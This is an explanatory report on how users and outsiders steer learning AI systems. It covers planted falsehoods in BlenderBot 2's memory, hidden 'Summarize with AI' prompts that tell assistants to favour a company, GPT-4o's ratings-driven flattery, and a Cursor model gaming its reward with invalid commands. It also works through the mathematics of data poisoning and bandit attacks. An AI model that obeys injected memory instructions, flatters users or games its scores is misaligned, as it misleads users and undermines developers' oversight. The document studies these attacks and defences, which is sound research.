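To test whether the stored falsehoods would resurface, the researchers followed each one with a long stretch of unrelated small talk and then asked about its topic. With memory alone, BlenderBot 2 stated the falsehood in 59.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 13.3 per cent in the same conversations without the planted memory. When the bot could also search the internet, the figures were 50.8 and 20.3 per cent.

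The second figure in each pair is the kind of baseline that is missing for Tay. BlenderBot 2 sometimes repeated these falsehoods even without the planted memory, probably because of its training text or search results, but the planted memory made it do so far more often.

The rise is probably larger than a more casual attempt would produce. Atkins and colleagues sent each planted message five times, so copies could fill all five places in the bot's recall, whereas a real user's memory would contain competing notes on some topics. The wording of the question also made a great difference. The memory-only bot brought up the planted claim about aliens 84 per cent of the time when asked what people know about Area 51, the American military base, but only 4 per cent of the time when asked directly whether the base contains aliens. A suspicious user who checked by asking a direct question could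 therefore easily get a reassuring answer while the note was still there.

For this attack, an attacker needs either a few minutes with someone else's chatbot or access to one whose users share a single memory, as a family or an office might. The experiment used one memory at a time and did not test how far a falsehood would spread among people who shared it.

### Companies that write to other people's assistants

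In 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a way to influence a person's AI assistant without access to their account. Some web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The researchers found buttons whose hidden request also told the assistant to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. The reader's click submits the request, so the assistant receives it as if the reader had typed it.

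They examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some had tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Free tools for making such buttons were already circulating, advertised as a way to help a website "build presence in AI memory".

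These figures are for attempts. Microsoft did not report how many readers clicked, how many notes the assistants saved, or whether anyone received different advice as a result. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells both an assistant and software for detecting these links, so it has some stake in the story. Still, the wording of the prompts is good evidence that dozens of ordinary companies were trying to change what an assistant would later tell somebody else.

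Each click affects only one account, which limits the damage. A user who finds the note can delete it, and Microsoft's Copilot lists its saved memories in its settings. But someone who clicked a button for a summary has no particular reason to look there.

### Who can write to the weights, and how fast

A user's input takes longer to reach the weights, and whether it does depends on whose interactions the developer chooses to train on. The large chatbot companies mostly choose the general public's. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations to improve it, unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* adds that sharing is on by default for personal accounts, free or paid, and that opting out covers only new conversations. Anthropic began asking users of its chatbot Claude for the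 same permission in August 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as giving people a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that the company had previously trained on such data only if users opted in.

Sending feedback can include conversations that a user's settings would otherwise exclude. If a user who has opted out of training presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Similarly, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from a user who has turned off the setting that saves activity includes up to the last 24 hours of their chats.

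At Google, human reviewers read a selection of these conversations, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. In those cases the user provides the question, but an employee or contractor determines the answer the model is trained on. A troll therefore has much less influence than he would if the model were trained directly on his words.

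Users can only partly remove their input. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training. It promises to leave deleted chats out of future training, but this doesn't cover models it has already trained. None of the three companies gives a retraining schedule in these policies, so users can learn that a conversation may enter the weights but not when.

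Anyone with a free account can contribute to the next model's training, but business customers usually don't. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's new terms don't apply to its commercial services.

Coding tools get a clearer signal than chatbots, because a programmer either keeps a suggestion or discards it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced in March 2026 that it would train on individual subscribers' use of its assistant Copilot unless they opt out. It had earlier found that people accepted more of its suggestions after it trained on data from Microsoft employees. From 24 April the data included suggestions that users had accepted or modified, their ratings, and the code around the cursor. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the company does not train on private code in storage, but may use snippets that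 pass through Copilot while someone is working on that code.

Cursor, a rival coding tool, retrains much faster than any schedule the chatbot companies have announced. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model trains on scores for its actions. Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model, and found it highly effective. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens, or pieces of words, from people's use of the current version and turns their reactions into scores. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies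 fell by 3.13 per cent.

Despite the name, this is periodic retraining at very short intervals. Nobody could read billions of tokens in five hours, so software has to do the checking that people might do over a month. It also matters what the software counts. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, and Jackson and colleagues found that the model had begun to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never lowered its score. Cursor then counted them as failures.

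Personal agents, which manage files or write code for one person over many sessions, typically keep the same weights after release and at best save what they learn in an external memory, according to *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, November 2026). The paper proposes training each agent overnight on its own user's sessions, so the changes would last but affect only that user. Each night's training would use only that day's sessions and start from the previous night's weights, so undoing one bad day a month later could mean discarding the whole month's training.

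An experimental system called OpenClaw-RL is closer to what people imagined Tay to be. It takes a training step after every 16 samples from live conversation, while people keep using it. A second model reads each user's next message to judge whether the previous reply was good (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *OpenClaw-RL*). If the message contains a correction, the second model also turns that correction into a hint for training.

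Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users simulated by a language model: a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply, given before the user had mentioned any preferences, to suit that user three times in a row. This took 15 sessions on average when each user had a separate model and about 10 when all three shared one.

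The shared model therefore adapted faster. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the three users' aims were related. Sharing a model also meant that each user's reactions changed the weights used to answer the other two. The experiment measured only how soon each user was satisfied, so it doesn't show how much the student's taste affected the replies to the teacher.

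## Passive feedback and deliberate steering

In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, the three simulated users who shared a model changed its weights just by reacting to its replies. Nothing in the experiment gave any of them a reason to influence the other two. Their effect on the model was a *passive feedback effect*, a change in a learning system caused by users who are not trying to change it. *Steering* means choosing one's interactions to change how a learning system will behave later.

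A developer who knows how ordinary users behave may be able to predict the effects of passive feedback. Deliberate steering is harder to predict because it can come from a few people with an aim that other users don't share, and they can change their methods when the developer responds.

### One rule for updating the weights

Both kinds of change can pass through the same step. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes a learning system as a machine that someone could operate by choosing what to feed it. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

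w′ = f(w, d)

where w is the current weights, d is the incoming data, f is the training procedure and w′ is the new weights. In a common version of f, the program works out which small change to the weights would most reduce its errors on d, and makes that change. With online learning, d is a single interaction. With periodic retraining, it is a whole batch.

In the passive case, the data depend on the system that people are already using. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics of this. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts, as when a traffic app reports that a road is clear and drivers then fill it. In the paper's notation, D(w) is the data that result when a system with weights w is in use, so the update becomes w′ = f(w, D(w)).

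The paper's main example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The paper also gives a small model of a biased coin, which can be adapted to the bank. To illustrate with unrealistically high default rates, suppose the bank starts by charging everyone the same interest, and 70 per cent of risky-looking borrowers default. The bank trains its model on these results and raises those borrowers' interest, and their default rate rises to 75 per cent. It retrains and raises the interest a little more, and the rate reaches 76.25 per cent. After a few more rounds, the rate settles just under 77 per cent, where further retraining no longer changes it.

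Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point *performatively stable*. The bank's predictions now match what happens, but partly because the bank helped cause it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such points to echo chambers, because the data that the model produces never give a reason to change it.

Retraining can fail to settle down, but Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles at a stable point if ε is smaller than γ/β. Here ε is how far the data can move when the weights move, γ is how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which training pushes the weights. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by εβ/γ or less. In the bank example, each round shrinks the distance to a quarter of what it was.

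Only the bank in this loop is searching for the weights that best fit the latest data; the borrowers are trying to pay their bills. A similar loop can arise when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that repeated training of this kind can make a model's output lose variety or degenerate. Most people who post machine-written text online presumably don't intend this.

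### Choosing the data to reach a target

In steering, someone adds data s that they have chosen, so the update becomes w′ = f(w, D(w) + s). The learner still searches for the weights that best fit its data, but that search now sits inside a second one, in which the steerer looks for data that will lead the learner to the result they want with an acceptable amount of effort. Researchers call this a two-level (or bilevel) optimization problem, and it is a standard description of attacks on training data in surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

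The story program had processed "once upon a" 100 times. If a prankster then sends it n messages that continue the phrase with "Tuesday", the program will give "Tuesday" a chance of n/(100 + n). The program's search is the easy task of calculating that fraction, while the prankster is searching for the smallest n that achieves the aim. An even chance of "Tuesday" takes 100 messages and a 90 per cent chance takes 900, so a prankster might accept a lower chance in order to send fewer messages.

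The order of the examples also matters for a system that updates continuously, and planning ahead reduces the number needed. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (2018) compared two ways of moving a simple learner to chosen weights. In three comparisons, picking the best example at each step took 219, 241 and 310 examples, while planning the whole sequence took 151, 153 and 259.

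Few real steerers could calculate such a sequence, because they don't know f. Zhu points out that they can instead probe the system and learn from its responses. How well this works probably depends on how often the developer retrains the model. If a developer retrained a chatbot only every few weeks or months, a group would have to wait that long to see its effect, but with a model like Cursor's it could see the result the same day.

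Someone steering a system also does not need a precise target. *Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes attackers who want to cause particular errors from those who want to cause as many errors as possible, to make the system useless.

The mathematics of performative prediction doesn't separate passive effects from steering as neatly as these definitions do. Perdomo and colleagues' D(w) covers *strategic classification*, in which people change how they look to a system in order to get a better decision. An applicant might close some credit cards because the bank's current model marks people down for having many. The applicant acts deliberately, but wants a loan now and has no interest in the bank's next model. Any effect on that model is passive. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also use the word "steering" the other way round, for a platform that uses its predictions to move people.)

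### If learning were switched off

A practical test for steering is whether the person would act differently if they knew learning was switched off. A prankster who wants strangers to read about Tuesday would stop, but the loan applicant would still close the credit cards.

A yes on this test doesn't always indicate an attempt to steer the system, so one also has to ask why the person would act differently. A patient might tell a chatbot about an illness only if it were not learning, because they want privacy and not because they want to change the chatbot. The test also concerns what people believe about the system, since someone can try hard to steer one whose weights never change.

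Most of what is known about Tay's trolls suggests that they would have carried on even if its weights had been fixed. Know Your Meme counts more than 15 screenshots of exchanges with Tay in the 4chan thread. A screenshot of a bot praising Hitler is just as funny to that audience whether or not the bot learns, and "repeat after me" would have worked equally well. Some trolls may have hoped to corrupt Tay for everyone, since Microsoft had advertised that it learned, but nobody seems to have asked them about their motives.

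If Microsoft had trained a later bot on those conversations, the users hunting for screenshots would have changed that bot without trying to. That would have been an ugly case of passive feedback. Feedback is passive when people aren't trying to influence what the system learns, even if they are malicious in other ways.

#### Listeners who train their recommender

The results differ for music listeners. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that came close to removing the system's learning. They recruited 750 people to use a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, and analysed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random, so nothing the participants did affected what they heard during the sessions.

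The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked 6.9 more times on controls such as pause and rewind. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more data.

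Before the second session, some participants also heard how the algorithm learned. Those told that it gave more weight to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 among those told that it gave more weight to listening time. Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but that explains the extra pausing and rewinding less well, because the instructions never mentioned either. The promise of recommendations also had a larger effect on frequent users of Spotify or similar services (4.7 extra ratings, against 1.5 for the others), which is consistent with people steering more when they have more to gain.

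This is an imperfect version of the test, because participants in the comparison group still thought someone was learning from them, if only about the public's taste. It also gives averages, so it can't show how many people steered. To find out, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they did this on real platforms. They had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times, and on average it classed 47 per cent as clearly doing so, 28 per cent as not and 25 per cent as unclear. The share varied a good deal between runs, so "nearly half" is a rough figure.

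One participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones. One left YouTube playing in an empty room to seem unpredictable. Most of them wanted better recommendations, which the platform also tries to provide, but each misrepresented their taste to it at least once.

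A platform can misread such reports. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tries a new algorithm, finds that users click "like" more often, and concludes that they prefer it. But users may like the new algorithm's suggestions less and be clicking more to correct it.

#### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which score answers for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought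 users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings were only one possible cause. OpenAI called this an early assessment. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The test is awkward to apply here. People who press thumbs-up may do so because they expect OpenAI to use the rating, and some wouldn't bother if they knew it wasn't used. In that weak sense they are steering. But they were presumably asking for more good answers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was trying to make ChatGPT flatter strangers. It is better to ask whether they aimed at the change that occurred. As far as anyone knows they didn't, so the flattery was a passive feedback effect.

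The trouble with OpenAI's flattering model was mostly that a thumbs-up is an imperfect measure of a good answer. It is not a very good example of performative prediction, which would require the model to change how people rated answers and OpenAI to train on the new ratings. OpenAI described a single update, which it withdrew within days.

### Goodhart's law

Problems with imperfect measures often go under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link with the real goal:

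- *Regressional*: choosing whatever scores highest also selects for things that raise the score without serving the goal.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes to which optimization pushes it.
- *Causal*: the optimizer's own action changes the relationship. Their example is someone who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, and builds so many that the windmills slow the wind.
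- *Adversarial*: somebody else, with a different goal, breaks the link.

GPT-4o's flattery fits the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. A pleasant manner raises ratings a little even when the answer is no better, and training a model harder on ratings can turn it from pleasant to fawning. The bank that drives its customers into default is closer to the causal variant.

Hostile steering belongs in the adversarial category. In the case that Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, an outsider knows which measure the optimizer will select on and acts in advance to exploit it. In their simple model, the measure is the optimizer's goal plus an irrelevant factor, X. The outsider arranges for their own goal to do well wherever X is high. When the optimizer picks the highest scores, it picks high values of X, which also serve the outsider's goal.

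Suppose a company trains its chatbot on the conversations that users rated highest. A supplement seller could use many accounts to hold conversations in which the chatbot recommends the product, then rate those conversations highly. The seller benefits only once the company trains on them. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the outsider "hijacks" the optimizer's selection, which is also a fair description of the two-level problem.

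*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) later classified the cases that involve several parties. In *input spoofing*, someone adds false evidence to a system's training data, such as fake reviews. In *input filtering*, someone hides true evidence, for example by discouraging the least satisfied customers from posting reviews. People can therefore steer a system by withholding evidence, as did the listeners who wouldn't "like" a song they enjoyed. Manheim's "accidental steering", despite its name, is closer to a passive effect, in which several parties, each acting sensibly, push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't expect.

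*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that it is defined by who is acting while regressional and extremal effects are defined by statistics (a complaint the author has since partly withdrawn). Steering probably has to be defined by who is acting, because a thumbs-up from a flattered user and one from the supplement seller can look identical in a log even though the two people pressed the button for different reasons.

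### Steering that people might want

Steering also differs from adversarial Goodhart effects in that it need not harm anyone. A teacher who chooses examples to help a learner solves the same two-level problem as an attacker, and Zhu notes that the same mathematics applies to personalised education. Developers steer their own models when they add training examples to improve robustness.

Users can also steer a system together, openly and for reasons many people would accept. Researchers call this *algorithmic collective action*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that music-streaming listeners who coordinated changes to their playlists could influence a recommender while largely preserving other people's recommendations. The strategy required little technical skill. The study presents such authentic participation as a way for users to counter the power of platforms,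 and contrasts it with the artificial and sometimes malicious data that attackers use.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, also treat collective action as a complement to regulation and companies' own design choices. They study what happens when several groups with different sizes and strategies act on the same classifier. Their simulations draw on cities adapting to climate change, where residents might well have different but reasonable aims.

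Whether a company consents is therefore a separate question from whether steering is justified. A developer might object to a campaign that most users would support, and the campaign would then count as data poisoning. Even a benign campaign moves some influence over the system from its developer to whoever organises best, and the other users may not know it.

### The argument in four premises

The general worry that people attach to Tay can be set out as an argument:

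1. What users do changes how the system behaves later.
2. Some users choose what they do for that purpose.
3. The developer does not reliably screen out their contributions in time.
4. The change persists and reaches other people.

If all four hold, people outside the company partly set what the system is optimized toward. The developer still chooses f, the training procedure, including how it scores an answer. But outsiders choose part of d, and training moves the weights toward whatever scores well on d. The argument doesn't establish how large that part is or whether they use it badly.

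All four premises have to hold for the same system, and no case so far clearly meets that condition. Nobody has shown that Tay's conversations changed it. The listeners in Cen and colleagues' study were trying to influence a player that chose songs at random. GPT-4o did change for a great many people, but apparently nobody intended the flattery. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons come closest, but nobody has shown that they changed any assistant's advice, and each click could affect only one account.

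#### Whether interactions change the system in a chosen direction

Training on users' data changes a model, but the data are so noisy that the change may not be in a direction any user could choose. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the feedback that people give during a conversation, such as pointing out a mistake. They used the content of complaints to write better answers, and training on those answers improved the model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The simpler method of promoting replies that users praised and suppressing those they criticised could make a model worse.

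This counts more against users' control over how a model changes than against the premise that they can change it, since a model that gets worse has still changed. The April update to GPT-4o is some evidence that ratings can push a model in a recognisable direction, but OpenAI changed several things at once. A developer could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with the disputed interactions and one without, and asking both the same questions. OpenAI could do this with the April update by leaving only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of one copy.

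#### Whether anyone means to change it

People who appear to be steering what a model learns often just want to influence its next reply. Liu and colleagues looked at requests whose replies had drawn praise on a site where people compare chatbots. In many of them, users were trying to get a model to help with something harmful, and they praised it to encourage it to continue. Because the next reply depends on the context, these users would praise a model with fixed weights just as much. A developer who trained on the praised replies would still teach the model to help with such requests, but the feedback would be passive because the users were not trying to affect its training.

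Even people who steer may care only about their own recommendations, as most of Cen and colleagues' listeners apparently did. Repeating their experiment with a shared chatbot would help. Researchers could tell some users that their ratings will train the version everyone uses, tell others that the company will discard the ratings, and see whether the two groups rate differently. The hidden requests in the "Summarize with AI" buttons show that companies already try to influence what an assistant retains, because asking it to remember a brand would be pointless if it forgot everything.

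#### Whether the developer catches it

Developers who retrain periodically have time to filter the data, test the new model and withdraw it if it goes wrong. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

OpenAI's checks before release had missed the model's flattery. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. A small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive. OpenAI had partly relied on users' approval to check a model that had become too geared towards winning it.

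Deliberate steering might be easier or harder to catch than the flattery that GPT-4o learned from user feedback. A campaign that changed answers on one obscure subject might never attract as much attention. But a campaign can leave traces, such as many new accounts with similar wording, while the flattery came from ordinary people rating answers honestly. A developer could test this by having its staff plant known steering attempts among real users' data and counting how many still affect a release candidate.

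#### Whether the change lasts and spreads

The mathematics of performative prediction gives a good reason to doubt that steering lasts. Under the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, retraining leads to the same stable point from any starting weights. Suppose pranksters feed the bank false records until it predicts that every risky-looking borrower will default. If they then stop, and the bank retrains only on new, genuine results, its predicted default rate for these borrowers falls to 82.5 per cent, then 78.1, then 77.0, so three rounds of retraining almost erase the effect of the prank.

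Real chatbots may not recover like this. The theorem requires an error measure with a single, well-curved minimum, which the large neural networks behind chatbots don't have. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to settle when the theorem's conditions aren't met. A developer that keeps old conversations in its training data also keeps whatever the pranksters put there. A group with a lasting interest, such as the supplement seller, has no reason to stop trying to steer the chatbot.

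A change can also last without spreading, if it stays in the memory stored for one user or in that user's recommendations. Researchers would therefore need to test a shared model over several releases after a known campaign ended, using accounts that took no part in it. They would also need to compare it with an otherwise identical model that was not exposed to the campaign, because a model can drift for many other reasons.

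## How small a group can steer a learner

Most campaigns to steer a popular system involve only a tiny fraction of its users. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much influence such a small group can have.

### A running average

In one of the simplest forms of online learning, the learner keeps a single number, its estimate, and moves it a fixed fraction of the way, say 1 per cent, towards each new input. If the estimate is m and the next input is x, the new estimate is m + 0.01(x − m). The estimate might represent how strongly a chatbot recommends a product, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as strongly as possible).

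A *coordinated group* is a set of people, or of accounts run by one person, that sends a learner inputs chosen for a shared aim. In this example, the group always sends 1 and accounts for 10 per cent of the messages, while ordinary users always send 0. The average input is 0.1, so the estimate rises from 0 to about 0.1 and hovers there. After n messages, its average value is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). This reaches 0.05, the halfway point, after about 69 messages, of which the group sends only about seven.

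The size of the step affects how fast the estimate moves but not where it settles. With steps of 0.1 per cent, the estimate would take about 693 messages to get halfway and would still settle at 0.1. If the group stopped, the effect would fade as fast as it built up, so a learner with 1 per cent steps would lose half of the remaining change every 69 messages.

The group's influence is proportional to its numbers here only because nobody can send a value above 1. If the learner accepts any number and the group sends the value 10, the estimate settles at 1. A group with only 1 per cent of the messages could get the same result by sending the value 100. A developer can easily cap a star rating, but a comparable limit for sentences is much less obvious.

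### A rare topic

A group's share of all messages can greatly understate its influence if the learner treats topics separately, as any useful chatbot has to. Suppose that a group sends 1,000 of a million messages, all on one topic that other people raise once in 100,000 messages. The other 999,000 messages include about ten on that topic. The group therefore sends 0.1 per cent of all messages but about 99 per cent of those on the topic.

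| How often other people raise the topic | Their messages on it, per million | Share of the topic held by a group sending 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 messages | 99,900 | 1% |
| Once in 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| Once in 100,000 | 10 | 99% |

If the learner kept a separate running average for each topic, its estimate for the rarest one would settle at about 0.99. Language models don't separate topics this neatly, and what a model has learned about related subjects may weaken the group's influence. Even so, a developer can't tell whether a campaign was harmless just from knowing that it sent one message in a thousand.

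### The theory of collective action

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of the rare-topic example. In their setup, a company trains a classifier, a program that labels inputs, and a group controls part of the training data. The group adds a signal to its inputs, such as a watermark in a video or unusual formatting in a résumé, and gives them all the same label. It succeeds if the classifier later gives that label to other inputs with the signal.

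For a classifier that always picks the most common label in its training data for each input, the theorem is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

where

- S(α) is the chance that the classifier gives the target label to a randomly chosen person's input after someone adds the signal to it.
- α (alpha) is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal.
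- Δ (delta) is how far the target label trails the most common label among ordinary examples with the signal, in the worst case. It is 1 if those examples always have some other label, and 0 if the target label already leads.

The proof works like a vote at each input that carries the signal. The group's examples all count towards the target label. Ordinary examples count against it by a margin of at most Δ, and they can outvote the group's examples only at inputs where they are common by comparison. There can't be many such inputs, because at most a share ξ of ordinary data carries the signal.

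For the rare topic, α is 0.001, ξ is 0.00001 and Δ is at most 1. The theorem therefore subtracts at most 999 × 0.00001, or about 0.01, from 1, which guarantees at least 99 per cent success. Solved for α, it shows that a share of Δξ/(1 − S* + Δξ) is enough to guarantee a chosen success rate S*. For 90 per cent success on the rare topic, that share is about one message in 10,000.

Even that figure is conservative, because a classifier outputs only the top label. If everyone in the group sent the same input, 11 messages would outvote the ten ordinary ones. The theorem requires more because it also covers groups that spread their examples over many inputs.

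Real classifiers don't match their training data perfectly, which makes them a little harder to steer. Hardt and colleagues measure the mismatch with another number, ε (epsilon), and their August 2024 revision corrected how the results depend on it. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound for a single group with (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) in place of Δ. If Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 1.5, so the guarantee for the rare topic falls from 99 per cent to about 98.5.

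#### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model to predict up to ten IT skills from each résumé. The group trying to steer the model put a rarely used dash into its résumés at regular intervals and changed their labels to a chosen skill. Fewer than 125 such résumés, under 0.5 per cent of the training data, were enough to make the model consistently give that label to new résumés with the dash.

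On many platforms, people control what they write but not how it is labelled. When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target label, which was between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset. The model then listed the target among its predicted skills, but didn't reliably rank it first. The researchers suspected that the ordinary data was too strongly associated with other labels. When they replaced a random fraction of the labels with arbitrary ones, the group controlled the top prediction far more often.

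Training a chatbot to imitate its users' messages is closer to the easier case, because a user supplies both the topic and what follows it. If the developer trains only on the chatbot's replies, a user first has to get the chatbot to say the words they want it to learn, perhaps by dictating them.

In this experiment, the group also succeeded only on résumés with the dash. Résumés without it get the usual predictions, so the result doesn't show that 125 people could make the model worse for everyone.

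Removing an association is harder for a group than planting one. In their 2026 paper, Battiloro and colleagues explain that a group planting an association can choose a signal that rarely appears in ordinary data, while a group trying to erase one has to overcome everyone whose data supports it. A group should therefore find it easier to invent a reputation for an obscure company than to change what a chatbot says about a famous one.

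#### Choosing the weights directly

Hardt and colleagues also ask how large a group must be to move a learner to particular weights. Suppose that, at those weights, ordinary data pushes the learner away with average strength a, and the group can push back with strength b. If the learner's error has a single minimum, the group can hold it there with a share of the data of at least a/(a + b).

In the running average, ordinary inputs of 0 pull an estimate of 1 down with strength 1, and the group's inputs of 10 pull it up with strength 9. To hold the estimate at 1, the group must supply 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, of the inputs, as before. When a target fits ordinary data almost as well as the original weights do, a is small, so a small group can reach it.

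Hardt and colleagues also have a result for large neural networks, but it requires a group that can see the model's current weights and adjust its data at every training step. It also requires a path to the group's target along which ordinary data never strongly counteracts the group's data. Few users of a commercial chatbot could meet any of these conditions.

### Order and timing

The theorem treats the group's messages and everyone else's as one pool, which suits periodic retraining. It leaves out the order of the messages, which matters when a system updates continuously. If a group sends 69 messages in a row, the running average's estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. If the group spreads the same 69 evenly through a total of 690 messages, the estimate averages no more than 0.1.

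Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, looked for the best times to interfere with simple classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples, on tasks such as telling handwritten digits apart and recognising spam. The attacker could alter a limited number of examples and aimed either to spoil the final classifier or to cause errors throughout the stream.

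When the learner's steps stayed the same size or shrank slowly, an attacker interested only in the final classifier did best by altering examples near the end, while one who wanted errors throughout tended to start early. When the steps shrank quickly, both attackers did best by altering early examples, because later ones hardly moved the weights. Learners whose steps shrank quickly were also the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent versions of the weights, so that no classifier depends heavily on a few inputs.

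Their attacker knew the whole stream in advance, along with the learner's settings and defences. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, took away the knowledge of future inputs. In one test, a learner sorted numbers into two clusters, and ordinary data would have drawn the centres of the clusters to −1 and 1. The attacker wanted them at −3 and 3, and could alter each number before it reached the learner. The researchers gave each attack a score that added together the distance from the target and the amount of tampering, so a lower score was better for the attacker:

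| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Choosing the best change at each step | 3,372 |
| Planning ahead without knowing the future | 1,265 |
| Planning with full knowledge of the future | 1,256 |

Planning ahead helped here too, and knowing the future added almost nothing. The attacker who planned ahead made large changes at first to move the centres near the target, then needed only small ones to keep them there. An attacker who looked only one step ahead never found the large early changes worthwhile. On ten real datasets, too, looking one step ahead worked little better than not attacking at all.

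These attackers could see and alter other people's data, which a chatbot's users can't normally do. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) found that when attackers were weaker and some standard defences were in place, the attack's success depended on how easy the learning problem was.

#### Learners that choose what to try

Early influence can matter even more when a learner also chooses what to try next. A *bandit algorithm*, named after slot machines, repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. It mostly picks the option with the best rewards so far and occasionally tries the others. A news site might use one to choose which article to show, counting each click as a reward.

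*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who wants a bandit algorithm to keep picking a poor option. The attacker can change each reward before the algorithm receives it, and lowers the reward whenever the algorithm picks a better option. After a few such rounds the better options look bad, so the algorithm rarely tries them and the attacker rarely has to intervene.

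As a result, the total amount of tampering grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which doubles when the rounds go from a thousand to a million. If the attacker raised the poor option's reward instead, the tampering would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the algorithm would pick that option nearly every time and the attacker would have to keep changing its reward.

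In a simulation with two options, one common algorithm picked the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without an attack. Another algorithm picked the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without one.

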